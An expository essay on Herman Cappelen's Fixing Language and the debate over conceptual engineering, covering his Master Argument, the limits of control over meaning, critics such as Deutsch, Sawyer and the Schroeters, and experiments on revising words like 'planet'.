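# Herman Cappelen's Fixing Language and what it implies for AI vocabulary

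## What Fixing Language proposes

*Fixing Language: An Essay on Conceptual Engineering* is a 2018 book by Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language at the University of Hong Kong. Conceptual engineering means assessing the words or concepts we think with, proposing improvements, and trying to put those improvements into use. Philosophers had long done this work under other names, but Cappelen's was the first book-length theory of it, as Koch (2019) observed in his *Review of Fixing Language*. Much of the later literature starts from the book, usually in disagreement. Cappelen holds that people should examine the meanings of their words and try to improve them, even though they have almost no control over whether a better meaning takes hold. This matters to anyone who wants to steer a public vocabulary, including that of artificial intelligence, where some people want to reform the meanings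 of "alignment", "safety" and "intelligence".

Two cases illustrate the activity. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet". Astronomers had been finding bodies about the size of Pluto beyond Neptune, and the existing use of the word didn't settle whether these were planets. Under the new definition, a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last test. The other case is the public dispute over whether "marriage" should cover same-sex couples. That word already had a traditional definition, but reformers thought it unjust.

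Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, divide conceptual engineering into assessing a word, proposing an improvement, and trying to implement it. The astronomers did all three within a few years, but a philosopher may stop after finding a fault. A word can be faulty because it hinders a science, as "planet" did, or serves an injustice, which was the complaint about "marriage". It can also lead people into bad reasoning or have no coherent meaning.

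### Extension, intension and what fixes them

Cappelen describes changes of meaning in terms of extension and intension. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. For our solar system, the extension of "planet" went from nine bodies to eight in 2006. The intension, which conceptual engineers want to change, is the rule that gives the extension in each possible situation. The 2006 rule covers hypothetical cases too, so Pluto would have been a planet if it had cleared its orbit. An extension can change while the intension stays the same. Koch points out that the extension of "woman" changes with every birth and death, though the rule for applying the word does not.

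Metasemantics studies why a word has the intension it has. "Gold" applies to the element with atomic number 79, and it did so for centuries before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, so something other than speakers' knowledge of chemistry must have made it apply to that element. Externalists say that meaning depends partly on facts outside speakers' heads. On a standard externalist account, early speakers pointed at samples and called the stuff "gold", and the word has applied ever since to whatever kind of stuff that was. Cogburn (2019), in his review of *Fixing Language*, concludes that beliefs about gold can change radically while the meaning of "gold" stays the same. Internalists, by contrast, think that meaning depends only on facts about the individual speaker.

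Cappelen is an externalist about all language, not only about words for natural kinds. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) quotes his list of the outside facts that matter to meaning: the experts in a community, the history of a word back to its introduction, complex patterns of use over time, and what the world happens to be like. A reformer can influence few of these, which is one reason Cappelen is pessimistic about our control over meaning.

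### The Master Argument

Why bother, then? Cappelen (2018), in *Conceptual Engineering*, answers with what he calls the Master Argument, in a version that he considers better than the one in the book. In outline it runs:

1. Any word that has a meaning could have had many similar meanings instead.
2. We have no good reason to think that the meaning it ended up with is the best of them, and typically a great many of the others would be better.
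3. When people speak, think and theorize, it matters that their words have good meanings.
4. So inquirers, whatever their topic, should assess the meanings of their central terms and try to improve them.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Epistemologists have proposed hundreds of intensions for "knows", and many differ only over odd situations such as Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified, true belief but is right by luck. "Knows" presumably has one of these intensions, and similar ones were available. Historical linguists also often document words moving from one meaning to a similar one.

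The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which combines a modest claim (the current meaning is probably not the best) with a bolder one (there are typically many better). Cappelen needs little to support the modest claim. Meanings came about through a long, messy process that nobody directed, and it would be surprising if such a process produced the best option every time.

J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, made the classic case for trusting everyday words more. In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) he wrote that they embody the experience of many generations, and that if a distinction has worked well in practical life, "it will not mark nothing". He added that ordinary language is "not the last word". Cappelen accepts Austin's point about distinctions but replies that one can mark something and still be a poor one for a new purpose, and that purposes change with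 technology, science and morals.

That is a fair defense of the modest claim, but Austin's point is a stronger objection to the bold one. If long use has tested a word's meaning, a philosopher's proposed replacement has to improve on it, and few may be able to. How far this protects a given word depends on whether people still want from it what their ancestors wanted. That is probably true of "excuse", but it was not true of "planet", because the people who shaped the old meaning did not know about the hundreds of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

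One meaning is usually better than another because it better serves a purpose. Cappelen takes this idea from Rudolf Carnap, who called the replacement of a vague notion by a more exact one "explication". One of Cappelen's examples is a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook. They argued that "belief" ought to apply to what Otto has written down, because the wider notion would be more unified and more useful in explanation. When critics said that English speakers don't use the word that way, they replied that they were not debating standard usage. Cappelen also imagines an all-knowing god who announces that, as a matter of semantic fact, "torture" does not apply to waterboarding. The debate over waterboarding would continue, which suggests that part of it was always about what the word should mean.

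Jorem and Löhr, whose objection Koch and colleagues report, deny that an intension can be good or bad at all. They say an intension is only a function from possible situations to sets of things, so whether "dog" picks out chihuahuas is by itself neither good nor bad. Cappelen would reply that the meanings a community attaches to its words strongly influence what its members can think about, and that these effects can be assessed. This seems enough to defend the premise, but it shifts the assessment from the intension itself to a community's having a word with that intension.

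The third premise allows a weaker reading, which Cappelen credits to David Plunkett, on which meanings perhaps need only be good enough. This would weaken the conclusion too, since inquirers could check their central terms and often leave them alone. Cappelen prefers something closer to permanent suspicion. In the book he holds that no part of language is safe from criticism, including the words used to criticize, and that this leaves no room for purely descriptive philosophy. Koch objects that such suspicion would make the work close to impossible, because anyone who assesses one word has to rely on others. The premises show only that any word might be defective, not that all of them are. In practice reformers take one word at a time and assume for the moment that the rest are in order. Cappelen later said something similar, quoting Otto Neurath's comparison of inquirers to sailors who must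 rebuild their ship on the open sea, a beam at a time.

### Leaving concepts out

Cappelen calls his theory the Austerity Framework. It holds that a conceptual engineer first tries to change a word's intension, and with it the word's extension, rather than a concept. Koch and colleagues quote his summary from the book that conceptual engineering "isn't about concepts, and there isn't really any engineering". The remark about engineering refers to the lack of control. His claim that conceptual engineering isn't about concepts sounds perverse, but he has reasons for it.

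Cappelen's main reason for doing without concepts is that there is no agreed account of what a concept is. Many psychologists mean a body of information that comes to mind by default when someone thinks of, say, dogs. Many philosophers mean a component of thoughts. Others doubt that concepts exist. A theory of conceptual engineering that relies on one of these accounts is subject to all the disputes about it. Most philosophers of language already use intensions and extensions, and Cappelen thinks these explain the same cases. Astronomers changed the rule for applying "planet", and it is not obvious what we add by saying that they also changed the concept of a planet. He keeps the adjective "conceptual" because of how it sounds. Cappelen and Plunkett concede in a footnote that "representational devices engineering" doesn't roll off the tongue.

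Edouard Machery, a philosopher of psychology, thinks the austerity leaves out what reformers care about, which is that people should classify well, infer reliably and avoid contradictions. How intensions bear on any of this is itself a matter of endless controversy, so in his view, as Koch and colleagues relate, Cappelen takes an unnecessary "semantic detour". The objection has force wherever the trouble with a word lies in the conclusions people draw from it. Two speakers might apply "immigrant" to exactly the same people in every possible situation and still leap to quite different conclusions about them. A change of intension would not touch that difference. (Sarah Sawyer has a separate argument for bringing concepts back, which turns on how a subject survives a change of meaning.)

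### A new meaning, a new word, or neither

Someone who finds a word defective can put up with it, abandon it, give it a better meaning, or coin a new word for that meaning.

Chalmers has proposed that philosophers who disagree about what freedom really is should instead list the various things "freedom" might mean and label them with subscripts, such as freedom₁ and freedom₂. Each meaning may be useful for something. He thinks it is uninteresting which of them the ordinary word picks out, and he calls an obsession with that question "fetishistic". Cappelen gives four reasons against a stronger view, which Chalmers does not hold, that new meanings should always get new words.

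Cappelen begins with lexical effects, the effects a word has on people apart from its meaning. By his estimate, the right to the name "Coca-Cola" accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the company's value. If the company had to sell the same drink under another name, people would buy less of it. "Marriage" works in a similar way. If a legislature had offered same-sex couples every right and duty of marriage on condition that they call themselves "zwagglebuggled", many would have refused, because they wanted the word and its effect on those who hear it. Cappelen uses this example cautiously, because it is an open question whether extending marriage to same-sex couples changed the word's meaning.

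His other reasons for keeping an old word are less about psychology. An old word ties a conversation together because the next use of "terrorism" connects with millions of past uses, while a new substitute would connect with none. The subscripts also depend on the plain word, because nobody can say which properties belong on the list for freedom without starting from "freedom". And if words like "family" help sustain social institutions, changing the meaning of "family" might change families, whereas a new word would not. Cappelen admits that this last reason is quite speculative.

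The Coca-Cola case shows that a name can influence buyers, but it doesn't show that names matter to inquiry. Cappelen says only that we have no reason to think theorists are immune. A reformer who keeps a word for its effects may also be exploiting feelings people have because of its old meaning. Cappelen recognizes this problem, and Koch reports that in the book he rejects using lexical effects to justify keeping an old word with a new meaning unless the reformer also argues that the subject has stayed the same.

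By 2023 Cappelen had grown more suspicious of old words. In *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), he argued that in most contexts people should stop using "democracy" and "democratic", though he was not arguing against elections. He gives four general grounds for abandoning a word. It may fail to pick out what its users, on reflection, want to talk about, and in the extreme case it refers to nothing, like "Vulcan", the name the astronomer Le Verrier gave to a planet that turned out not to exist. It may also cause disputes in which people talk past each other, or do harm in other ways. And better words may be available. Cappelen thinks all four grounds apply to "democracy". Most speakers agree that Norway is a democracy and North Korea is not. But he argues that nothing in their usage settles which kinds of decision the people must make (Norway leaves many important ones to judges and central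 bankers), how many people must take part, by what procedure, or in what social setting. His best guess is that the word means nothing.

Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, replies that the meaning of "democracy" is partly settled. He finds a common core in dictionaries and in political theorists' rival definitions, which is that a system is more democratic, at least in part, the more it lets the people influence decisions through fair processes. Governments that rig elections and pretend they were fair seem to understand the word this way too, since otherwise they would have no need to pretend. Kazankov concedes that this leaves open how much fairness a democracy needs, and that only empirical research could establish what ordinary speakers have in mind. His reply is a good objection to the claim that the word is meaningless, but a weaker one to the claim that better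 words are available, since anyone who can state the common core could say that instead. Kazankov answers that the word is still useful for directing people's attention to that fairness.

*Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025) challenges Cappelen's arguments as they apply to that discipline. In a critical notice of the book the same year, Delia Belleri considered awareness as an alternative to abandonment.

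Abandoning a word has a practical advantage over improving it, because a single speaker can do it today without changing what the word means for anyone else. Cappelen says he has given up "intuition" in this way. Getting everyone to stop using a word is ordinary social reform, and people pursue it through argument or by penalizing the word's use. He does not expect this to be easy. Almost everyone agrees that people should abandon racial slurs, but he thinks it unlikely that they will.

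## Whether anyone can control what a word means

Cappelen's externalism leads him to the view that people have, in Cogburn's summary, "little or no control" over conceptual engineering.

### Cappelen's argument

Cappelen starts with a word's origin, when somebody introduced it by pointing at samples or giving a description. This usually happened long ago and nobody wrote it down, so we can't find out what the person pointed at, and we can't change it. Other speakers then passed the word along. Most kept its reference (the thing or kind it picks out), but some did not, so a word's reference can shift without anyone deciding to change it.

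Later use also affects what a word means. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, a reply to critics, Cappelen says that an English word has billions of uses and that nobody has significant control over the sum of them.

Finally, nobody knows how all these facts together yield a meaning. Here Cappelen draws on Timothy Williamson, an externalist who thinks no algorithm leads from patterns of use to meanings. The connection may be too complex for any person to grasp.

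To change a word's meaning on purpose, a reformer would have to alter enough of the facts that determine it and predict the effect. Cappelen thinks reformers can't reliably do either. In his view, meanings change constantly, but nobody controls how.

Cappelen disagrees with Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett, who wrote in 2013 that changing a concept looks comparatively easy if internalism is true, because the concept's content then depends only on the individual, who can ignore what the experts are doing. He argues that much of what goes on inside a person is outside that person's control. Even if the meaning of her words depended on her intentions, it would not have to match them, because the function from intentions to meanings could produce something she never intended, or even the opposite of what she intended. Pollock (2020), in *Content internalism and conceptual engineering*, describes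 him as leaving it to internalists to show that his pessimism does not apply to them.

An internalist could fairly answer that our intentions are usually a decent guide to what we mean. But that wouldn't much help someone who wants to reform a public word, since she would still have to change what millions of other people have in mind when they use it.

### Why bother, then?

Cappelen answers that most thinking about how the world should be concerns things the thinker can't control. Discussing crime in Baltimore or poverty in Bangladesh with a friend has almost no effect on either, but we don't usually conclude that the discussion was a mistake. We have more control close to home. If Cappelen thinks his daughter shouldn't have an ice cream, at least in a few cases she doesn't get one. But when he campaigned for speed bumps in his own street, he found that even these were more or less out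 of his control. He thinks our control over changes of meaning is much closer to our control over crime in Baltimore than to his control over the speed bumps.

The comparison works well for a lone author but less well for groups, because a city government can fund a program against crime and count the crimes afterwards. To extend his pessimism about controlling meaning to academies, legislatures or large companies, Cappelen has to rely on the claim that nobody knows how use determines meaning.

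Laura and François Schroeter, who wrote one of the replies to the book, attack this part of the theory. They distinguish two readings of the claim that reference is "inscrutable". The mild reading is that we don't know exactly where a word stops applying, which they consider irrelevant to reform. The strong reading, which they call Cluelessness, is that none of our assumptions about what our words represent can be knowledge, and that our methods for improving those assumptions are unreliable too. The Schroeters think this is false. Any one of our beliefs about salmon could turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't follow that they could all be wrong at once. They add that reference is supposed to help explain what people do and which of their uses of a word are correct, and it could hardly do that if it were independent of everything those people believed.

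Cappelen also rejects Cluelessness, since everyone knows that "salmon" applies to all and only salmon. He thinks a speaker's other beliefs could all be false. Someone might pick up the name "Nancy" in conversation and assume it refers to a person when it refers to a mathematical object. But he says his argument doesn't depend on any of this. He concedes that lack of control doesn't follow logically from our incomplete knowledge of what fixes meaning. He thinks it does follow once we add that we can't change the past, that there are billions of uses, and that we wouldn't know how they combine to fix meaning even if we had a list of them.

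That is a reasonable reply to Cluelessness, but it is incomplete, because people often control things through mechanisms they don't understand. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, because they could see roughly which changes followed from what they did. A reformer similarly needs only some dependable regularities, and these may exist even if the full function is complex.

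The Schroeters also object that Cappelen reduces conceptual engineering to "flailing about" in the hope of stumbling in a better direction. He answers that we can control how we assess a word and design an improvement, and that we lack control only over putting the proposal into use. Similarly, we wouldn't say that a lecturer is flailing about just because the lecturer can't control how much students get out of a lecture.

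Cappelen is baffled that so many of his readers think meanings are easy to control. English has an enormous number of speakers with inconsistent preferences and plans, and the language would collapse if each of them could change its meanings. This is a good argument that not just anyone can easily control what a word means, but it is weaker where speakers' preferences agree or where most speakers have none. For example, few people had a strong view about what makes something a planet before astronomers voted on it, and those who objected mostly wanted Pluto to remain one.

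### Deutsch's dilemma

Max Deutsch, a philosopher at Cappelen's university, shares much of this pessimism and draws a harsher conclusion. In *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers* (2020), he argues that conceptual engineering is either something nobody knows how to do or too trivial to deserve the name.

He starts by distinguishing semantic meaning, which is what a word means in the language, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey by it on a particular occasion. Koch, in *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering*, gives the example of Sophie, who opens the curtains on a wet morning and exclaims that it's another beautiful day. Her speaker meaning is that the day is miserable, but the semantic meaning of her sentence is that it is beautiful. Speakers are more or less free to choose their speaker meanings, but not the semantic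 meanings of their words.

Suppose Deutsch announces that he will use "dog" to mean cats for the next minute. If he then says "dogs purr", his listeners are right to take him to be talking about cats. But he is still speaking English, and in English "dog" still applies to dogs. Now suppose he publishes a paper declaring that "dog" will always mean cats, and he attracts followers, who attract more followers. In his view, the only results are a group of people with an odd speaker meaning and a fair amount of misunderstanding. Deutsch accepts that words change their meanings ("meat" once meant food in general). But the implementation problem is that stipulation alone doesn't change them, and nobody knows how many speakers have to go along with it, how often, or for how long.

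Deutsch thinks serious proposals fail in the same way. Sally Haslanger, a feminist philosopher, proposed that a woman is, roughly, a person who faces subordination because of perceived bodily features that suggest a female role in reproduction. If the English word also applies to women whom nobody subordinates, her proposal has not changed that, and at most some of her readers now use "woman" as she does. (Haslanger later suggested that her account may describe what the word already means. In that case there would be nothing to implement.)

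Stipulation does work for a new word. Jennifer Nado, who defends conceptual engineering, stipulated that a "brollop" is a desk chair with five legs, and from then on it was true that brollops are chairs. She succeeded because "brollop" had no earlier meaning to displace. Deutsch finds this useful but unexciting. The economist who introduced "gross domestic product" showed insight in seeing that the quantity mattered, and naming it was easy. Philosophers have always coined technical terms, so they have little need for a new method of doing so. He allows that a few coinages, such as "sexual harassment", may do more than abbreviate a longer phrase.

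Someone can also add a technical sense to an old word. For voter registration, we can stipulate that an "adult" is anyone who has reached 18. The word keeps its ordinary sense, so a 17-year-old can be a borderline adult in that sense but definitely not an adult in the technical one. Deutsch sees only a superficial difference between this and stipulating a meaning for "brollop", since in neither case does the stipulated meaning replace an existing one.

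This seems too quick. Adding the sense may be easy, but the sense can matter a great deal, because in this example it decides who may vote. The old word also keeps its lexical effects, which "brollop" would lack. According to *On Stipulation*, a stipulation entitles speaker and audience to draw certain inferences, but other people can criticize or defeat it. A legislature is much better placed than a philosopher to overcome such challenges.

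### Where the difficulty comes from

Deutsch is also an externalist, and he and Cappelen defend a version of the view together in *Reference Without Deference*. But Deutsch denies that externalism is the root of the implementation problem. "Madagascar" once named a part of the African mainland and now names the island. Externalists can explain this change without anyone having had to change the past. Speakers began using the name in connection with the island, and present uses trace back to the island rather than to the mainland.

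This removes one of Cappelen's reasons for thinking that we can't control meaning. We can't change the original naming event, but later events can outweigh it. Deutsch quotes a passage from the book suggesting that we would have to change the past to change a meaning, though he doubts that Cappelen believes this.

Deutsch thinks the problem arises on any theory that says speakers' intentions to use a word in a new way are not enough to give it a new meaning. Suppose a name means whatever description most of its users associate with it, as some critics of externalism hold. A large group could decide to use "Einstein" to mean the inventor of the atomic bomb and still fail to change the name's meaning, because the group might not include most of the name's users.

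Deutsch agrees with Cappelen that various facts inside and outside speakers' heads determine a word's meaning, and that in any given case we don't know exactly which facts or how. But they disagree about what to do. Deutsch calls an attempted revision "a shot in the dark" and thinks telling philosophers to try one is terrible advice. He also sees less need for revision, because he thinks a word is good enough if it lets us talk about its subject, as "knowledge" lets us talk about knowledge.

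Koch replies that a word can work well most of the time and still break down in special cases. On one account, "true" works in daily life but leads to contradiction when someone says "this sentence is not true". Haslanger revised "woman" for a political purpose, which didn't require the existing word to be semantically broken.

### Long-range control

Koch thinks Cappelen and Deutsch set the standard for control too high. He distinguishes individual from collective control, and immediate control from control through long effort. For example, many people acting over decades can lower the world's carbon dioxide emissions, even though nobody can do so simply by deciding to. Koch calls this collective long-range control and argues that we have it over meanings. In his earlier paper, *The externalist challenge to conceptual engineering*, he disputes Cappelen's claim that conceptual engineering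 can do without such control.

His argument uses a causal theory of reference from Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt. On this theory, a word refers, roughly, to whatever causes most of the beliefs that dispose a speaker to use it. Suppose one person keeps telling another about dogs but calls them "cats". Gradually, more of the beliefs the listener connects with "cat" come from dogs. Once dogs are the main source of those beliefs, she refers to dogs when she says "cat". Evans thought that reference switches at some threshold, while Devitt thought that the word refers partly to each animal during the change. Either way, a reformer can try to change a word's meaning by using it as if it already had the new meaning and persuading as many people as possible to do the same.

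Deutsch had already objected that nobody can tell in advance whether such a plan will work. People who mean to apply a word only to the new kind may widely misapply it, and then something else becomes the main source of their beliefs. Koch answers that peace treaties and school reforms aren't guaranteed to work either, and challenges Deutsch to say how words are different.

We can measure emissions, but no instrument shows when a word's meaning has switched, so a campaign for a new meaning could succeed or fail without anyone being able to tell. It is not clear how much a reformer should mind. If nearly everyone now applies the word in the new way, draws the new conclusions and understands everyone else who does, she has most of what she wanted. Koch also remarks that few philosophers would deny that a large enough change in use, over a long enough time, changes the meaning.

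If changed use is most of what a reformer wants, she could aim at speaker meaning from the start. Mark Pinder takes this view in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning* (2021). Externalism is mainly a theory of semantic meaning, so on his view it has very little bearing on conceptual engineering. Koch similarly says that Deutsch has overlooked a project between changing the language and changing one's own usage, which is trying to get a whole group, such as the researchers in a field, to share a new speaker meaning. That is neither impossible nor trivial, since people working on the same problem need to know what their colleagues mean by its main terms.

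Deutsch worries that reformers who settle for changing speaker meaning are advising people not to aim at the literal truth. Suppose "woman" semantically applies to some people who are not subordinated, and a follower of Haslanger says "all women are subordinated". What she means may be true, but the sentence she utters is false. This does little harm in a seminar where everyone knows the definition. It does more harm in a newspaper or a court, where readers don't know the definition and take the words in their ordinary meaning. Reformers usually have the most at stake in these public uses, where relying on speaker meaning helps least.

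Some philosophers are more hopeful because they regard words as cultural artifacts, like tools or institutions. People often modify artifacts without understanding everything that shaped them. The analogy makes deliberate changes in meaning somewhat less mysterious, but it doesn't give a reformer control, because many other people use the same word and can ignore her changes. Whether they will is partly an empirical question.

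### Experiments on revision

Planned changes have sometimes caught on. *Conceptual Revision in Action* (Landes and Reuter 2025) lists the distinction between sex and gender, the replacement of "gross stress reaction" by "post-traumatic stress disorder", and the new definition of "planet". None of these came from philosophers who call themselves conceptual engineers. Those philosophers have mostly done no more than publish their proposals in journals.

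Landes and Reuter tried to produce such changes themselves. They recruited 1,091 people online, mostly in Britain, and gave 730 of them something to read. Some read about 200 words on why Pluto is not a planet, or on why birds are dinosaurs. Others read a longer version with pictures. Hours or days later (the median gap was about five hours), the researchers invited them to answer some general questions. They sent this survey from a different account and gave it a different look, because people who can tell what an experimenter hopes to find tend to supply it. After exclusions, they compared 548 readers with 361 people who had read nothing.

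The survey used three tests. Some participants completed a sentence such as "Pluto is ...", some listed three features that came to mind, and some picked out the planets or dinosaurs from four items that included Pluto or a seagull.

Both lessons strongly affected how people sorted the items. On the other two tests, people who had read the Pluto texts called Pluto a planet around 20 percentage points less often than the control group. The dinosaur texts made no significant difference on those tests, and people still described dinosaurs as extinct. A few minutes' reading changed how people classified things when asked, but had less effect on what came to mind unprompted.

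A follow-up study with 180 people suggested why "planet" was easier. Forty-nine per cent already agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16 per cent agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Participants also thought Pluto resembled a typical planet more than an eagle resembles a typical dinosaur, which may have made the lesson about Pluto easier to accept.

The experiment is limited evidence against Cappelen. It covered two scientific words, experts were behind both changes, and participants took the survey at most about three days after the reading. Landes and Reuter also used an internalist notion of concepts, so they measured what was in people's heads and not the semantic meaning of "planet". They say the intension of "dinosaur" never changed, because scientists discovered that birds belonged to the group. A skeptic could say that participants learned a fact about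 Pluto and birds, and Landes and Reuter admit that the sorting test may show no more than that. Still, the results support the first step of Koch's plan, since they show that people can be brought to apply a familiar word differently.

They also show how slow the process is. Landes and Reuter estimate from the control group that between 60 and 80 per cent of British and American users of the survey site still counted Pluto as a planet by default in December 2022, sixteen years after the vote. The vote had enormous publicity and the authority of the world's astronomers, both of which most reformers will lack.

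Even people who accept a new definition may keep drawing conclusions that fit only the old sense. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2025) examined how well competent thinkers reason with new senses of familiar words and found that they do not fully control the stereotypes a word brings to mind. Fischer therefore advises reformers to avoid new senses that require people to suppress features of a more dominant sense.

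Changing which word people choose seems easier than changing what they associate with a word. In an experiment reported in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer certain synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". Because the words were synonyms, participants could adopt the chatbot's choice without changing what they understood either word to mean. They used a given variant 61 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17 per cent of the time if it had used the alternative.

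## How a word can change meaning without changing the subject

Suppose a reform takes hold and "family" gets a new intension. A speaker in 1819 said that every family begins with a marriage, and a speaker today says that some don't. If the word changed its meaning in between, both sentences could be true, each in the language of its day, and the apparent disagreement would be only verbal. "What do families need?" would also have become a different question, and earlier work on it might not help answer the new one. Cappelen calls this Strawson's challenge, after P. F. Strawson, who objected in 1963 that Carnap's explications change the subject instead of solving philosophical problems.

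Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, points out that Strawson's own objection was broader. Strawson thought philosophers should describe the concepts people already have, much as grammarians describe the rules people already follow, so even a small revision would be beside the point. Reformers can simply reject this picture of philosophy. They are more troubled by a newer version of the objection, which assumes that some revisions keep the subject while others lose it. The word "meat" once covered food in general, and it has clearly changed subject since. If we argued with someone from the thirteenth century about whether potatoes are meat, we would talk past each other. Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, holds that an improvement in meaning differs from this kind of drift because it keeps the subject.

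### Saying the same thing

Cappelen's answer begins with how we report what people say. The standard for "smart" varies with the conversation. Suppose Ann compares Jill with her classmates, Bob compares her with the whole school, and both say "Jill is smart". Their sentences differ slightly in semantic content, so one could be true while the other is false. Yet we can correctly report that Ann and Bob both said that Jill is smart. This is samesaying, and Cappelen thinks most philosophers of language accept that it is possible despite small semantic differences.

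Cappelen therefore separates what a sentence means from what a speaker says by uttering it. The sentence's meaning helps determine what the speaker says, but no formula captures how. What she says also differs from her speaker meaning, since it doesn't depend only on her intentions.

Cappelen then applies this to words whose meanings change over time. If one person says "Families are important" before the meaning of "family" changes and another says it afterwards, we can report that both said that families are important, so both were talking about families. In his terms, topics are coarser than extensions and intensions, and several similar meanings can belong to one topic. For example, astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, but Pinder (2018) observes in *The Austerity Framework and Semantic Normativity* that nobody thinks the planetary sciences began that year. Sharing a word isn't enough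 to share a topic, however. Someone complaining about trolls on a message board and someone complaining about trolls in Dungeons and Dragons are talking about different topics.

### What holds a topic together

In his reply to critics, Cappelen names five factors relevant to whether a word keeps its topic, but he gives no necessary and sufficient conditions. He treats causal links between earlier and later uses as central. Detailed histories of particular words could show how these links work, though he thinks existing histories are a "confused dog's dinner" because they rarely separate changes of topic from changes of belief. Checklists can also help, and he likes one from the philosopher Peter Railton. For "freedom", it would cover truisms (freedom has something to do with agency), standard examples of free acts, and the usual inferences (reducing someone's freedom is bad, other things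 being equal).

Whether speakers are still on the same topic also depends on two factors that are less like ordinary historical facts. The first is what Cappelen calls contestation. Speakers can dispute whether the topic has changed, and the course of their dispute partly settles the answer. In the book he says of the limits of revision that "we make up the rules along the way". The second is the interests of whoever is interpreting the speakers, so two uses of a word may share a topic for one interpreter and not for another.

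Cappelen thinks a topic persists in the way a tree, a society or a word does. He draws on Williamson, who asked what unites the different events in the history of such things and thought it was usually a complex set of causal relations, almost never an unchanging ingredient. So Cappelen does not look for a single feature that stays the same as a word's meaning changes.

### Whether the disagreement is real

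Tim Sundell, another of the book's critics, accepts that we can often say of two speakers that "they are both talking about families", but objects that this explains nothing. If the speakers use "family" with different intensions, one can say "Families are G", the other can say "Families are not G", and both sentences can be true. We still need an explanation of what makes their disagreement real.

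Cappelen replies that he has given a theory, though not one that relies on an unchanging feature. He says a disagreement about what families are is substantive because it affects what people do and plan. A philosopher interested only in semantic contents may find that the speakers don't disagree, but Cappelen doesn't consider that interest superior, since people sometimes go to war over disagreements and aren't fighting about semantic content when they do.

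This shows that something is at stake, but not that the speakers contradict each other. Imagine a landlord who lets flats only to families and turns away an unmarried couple. He and the couple may mean different things by "family" and still be in conflict, because they want incompatible things. On Sundell and Plunkett's account, people in many such quarrels seem to be arguing about families but are really arguing about how to use the word. Koch notes that this account makes the disagreement genuine without appealing to topics. So Sundell's objection still has force. Cappelen explains why we describe the two sides as disagreeing about families, but their conflict may not depend on a shared topic.

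Sundell suggests that what persists is functional role, roughly the job a word or concept does for the people who use it. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, suggests that the functional role of certain social concepts can sometimes entitle critics to say they are improving those concepts rather than replacing them. Cappelen answers that reformers may want to change the job itself. If "family" has mostly helped people decide who inherits, a reformer might want it to help hospitals decide who may visit a patient, and we could still be talking about families. He also doubts that words have functions of the relevant kind, but he considers that argument more controversial. The family example counts against the view that a topic survives only if the function does, but it is compatible with Haslanger's more cautious claim, since a shared function could still be good evidence of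 a shared topic.

### Whether the interpreter matters

In *Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020), the Schroeters raise a separate worry about topics. Cappelen lets the topic vary with the interpreter, but whether people are debating rationally, and whether they are managing to pool what they know, surely doesn't vary that way. Suppose two biologists are arguing about whether viruses are alive. If one offers evidence that bears on the other's claim, that evidence is relevant whether we later describe the argument to a child or to an expert.

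Cappelen thinks the Schroeters' position is close to incoherent. As he reads them, they don't object to his view that what someone has said can vary with the interpreter. But if, relative to some interpreter, both biologists have said that viruses are alive, he doesn't see how they could have been talking about different topics.

Cappelen may be right that samesaying and topics go together, but if both vary with the interpreter, neither can be what makes the biologists' argument rational. He could appeal to the causal links between their uses of "alive", which don't depend on the interpreter. He would then need to say when such links are strong enough to make evidence for one person's claim relevant to another's, and he doesn't do so in his list of factors.

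### Topics without overlap

The two extensions in the "smart" example overlap a great deal, and Sawyer thinks the example depends on that overlap. If one person calls a five-year-old tall and another calls a professional basketball player tall, the heights they count as tall may not overlap, and we would say they are discussing different things. But Sawyer thinks a reform can keep its topic even if the word's old and new extensions don't overlap.

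Sawyer's main example is "Latino". Suppose the word once applied only to members of a biological race. There are no biological races, so the word applied to nobody and its extension was empty. Reformers then redefine it in social terms, and it applies to a great many people. The old and new extensions have no members in common, yet Sawyer says the topic was Latinos all along. She makes a similar point about "atom", whose definition once required atoms to be indivisible and now requires them to be divisible.

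Sawyer concludes that a word must have two connections to the world. Its meaning, which social practice determines, connects it to an extension. The concept it expresses connects it to a topic, and this connection depends on how thinkers are related to objective properties, regardless of convention. She draws on Tyler Burge's story of a man who fully understands the accepted definition of "sofa" but suspects that the whole community is wrong about what sofas are. He can doubt the definition only if his thoughts are about sofas independently of it. On Sawyer's view, the concept keeps the topic fixed while the practice around the word changes. The Austerity Framework does without concepts, so it has nothing to keep the topic fixed in this way.

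Cappelen answers that he never made overlap a requirement, though he admits that the book doesn't discuss such cases. He conjectures that "Latino" keeps its topic because most speakers' beliefs about who is Latino, and their standard examples, stay much the same through the change. A new definition that covered only blue-eyed Finns would change the topic in almost any setting. He thinks Sawyer's own reform could also change the topic in some settings. For example, if doctors were asking why earlier medicine had failed to track a biological category, a social definition would not continue their inquiry.

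He also doubts that concepts would help. Even if the link between a concept and a property doesn't depend on convention, the link between a word and a concept presumably does, so a word could slide from one concept to a neighbouring one. "Latino" seems to him to have done this, moving from a property that nobody has to one that many people have. He admits he can't prove it, because Sawyer hasn't said enough about what makes two concepts the same. He leaves open that she could show such a slide is impossible or always changes the topic.

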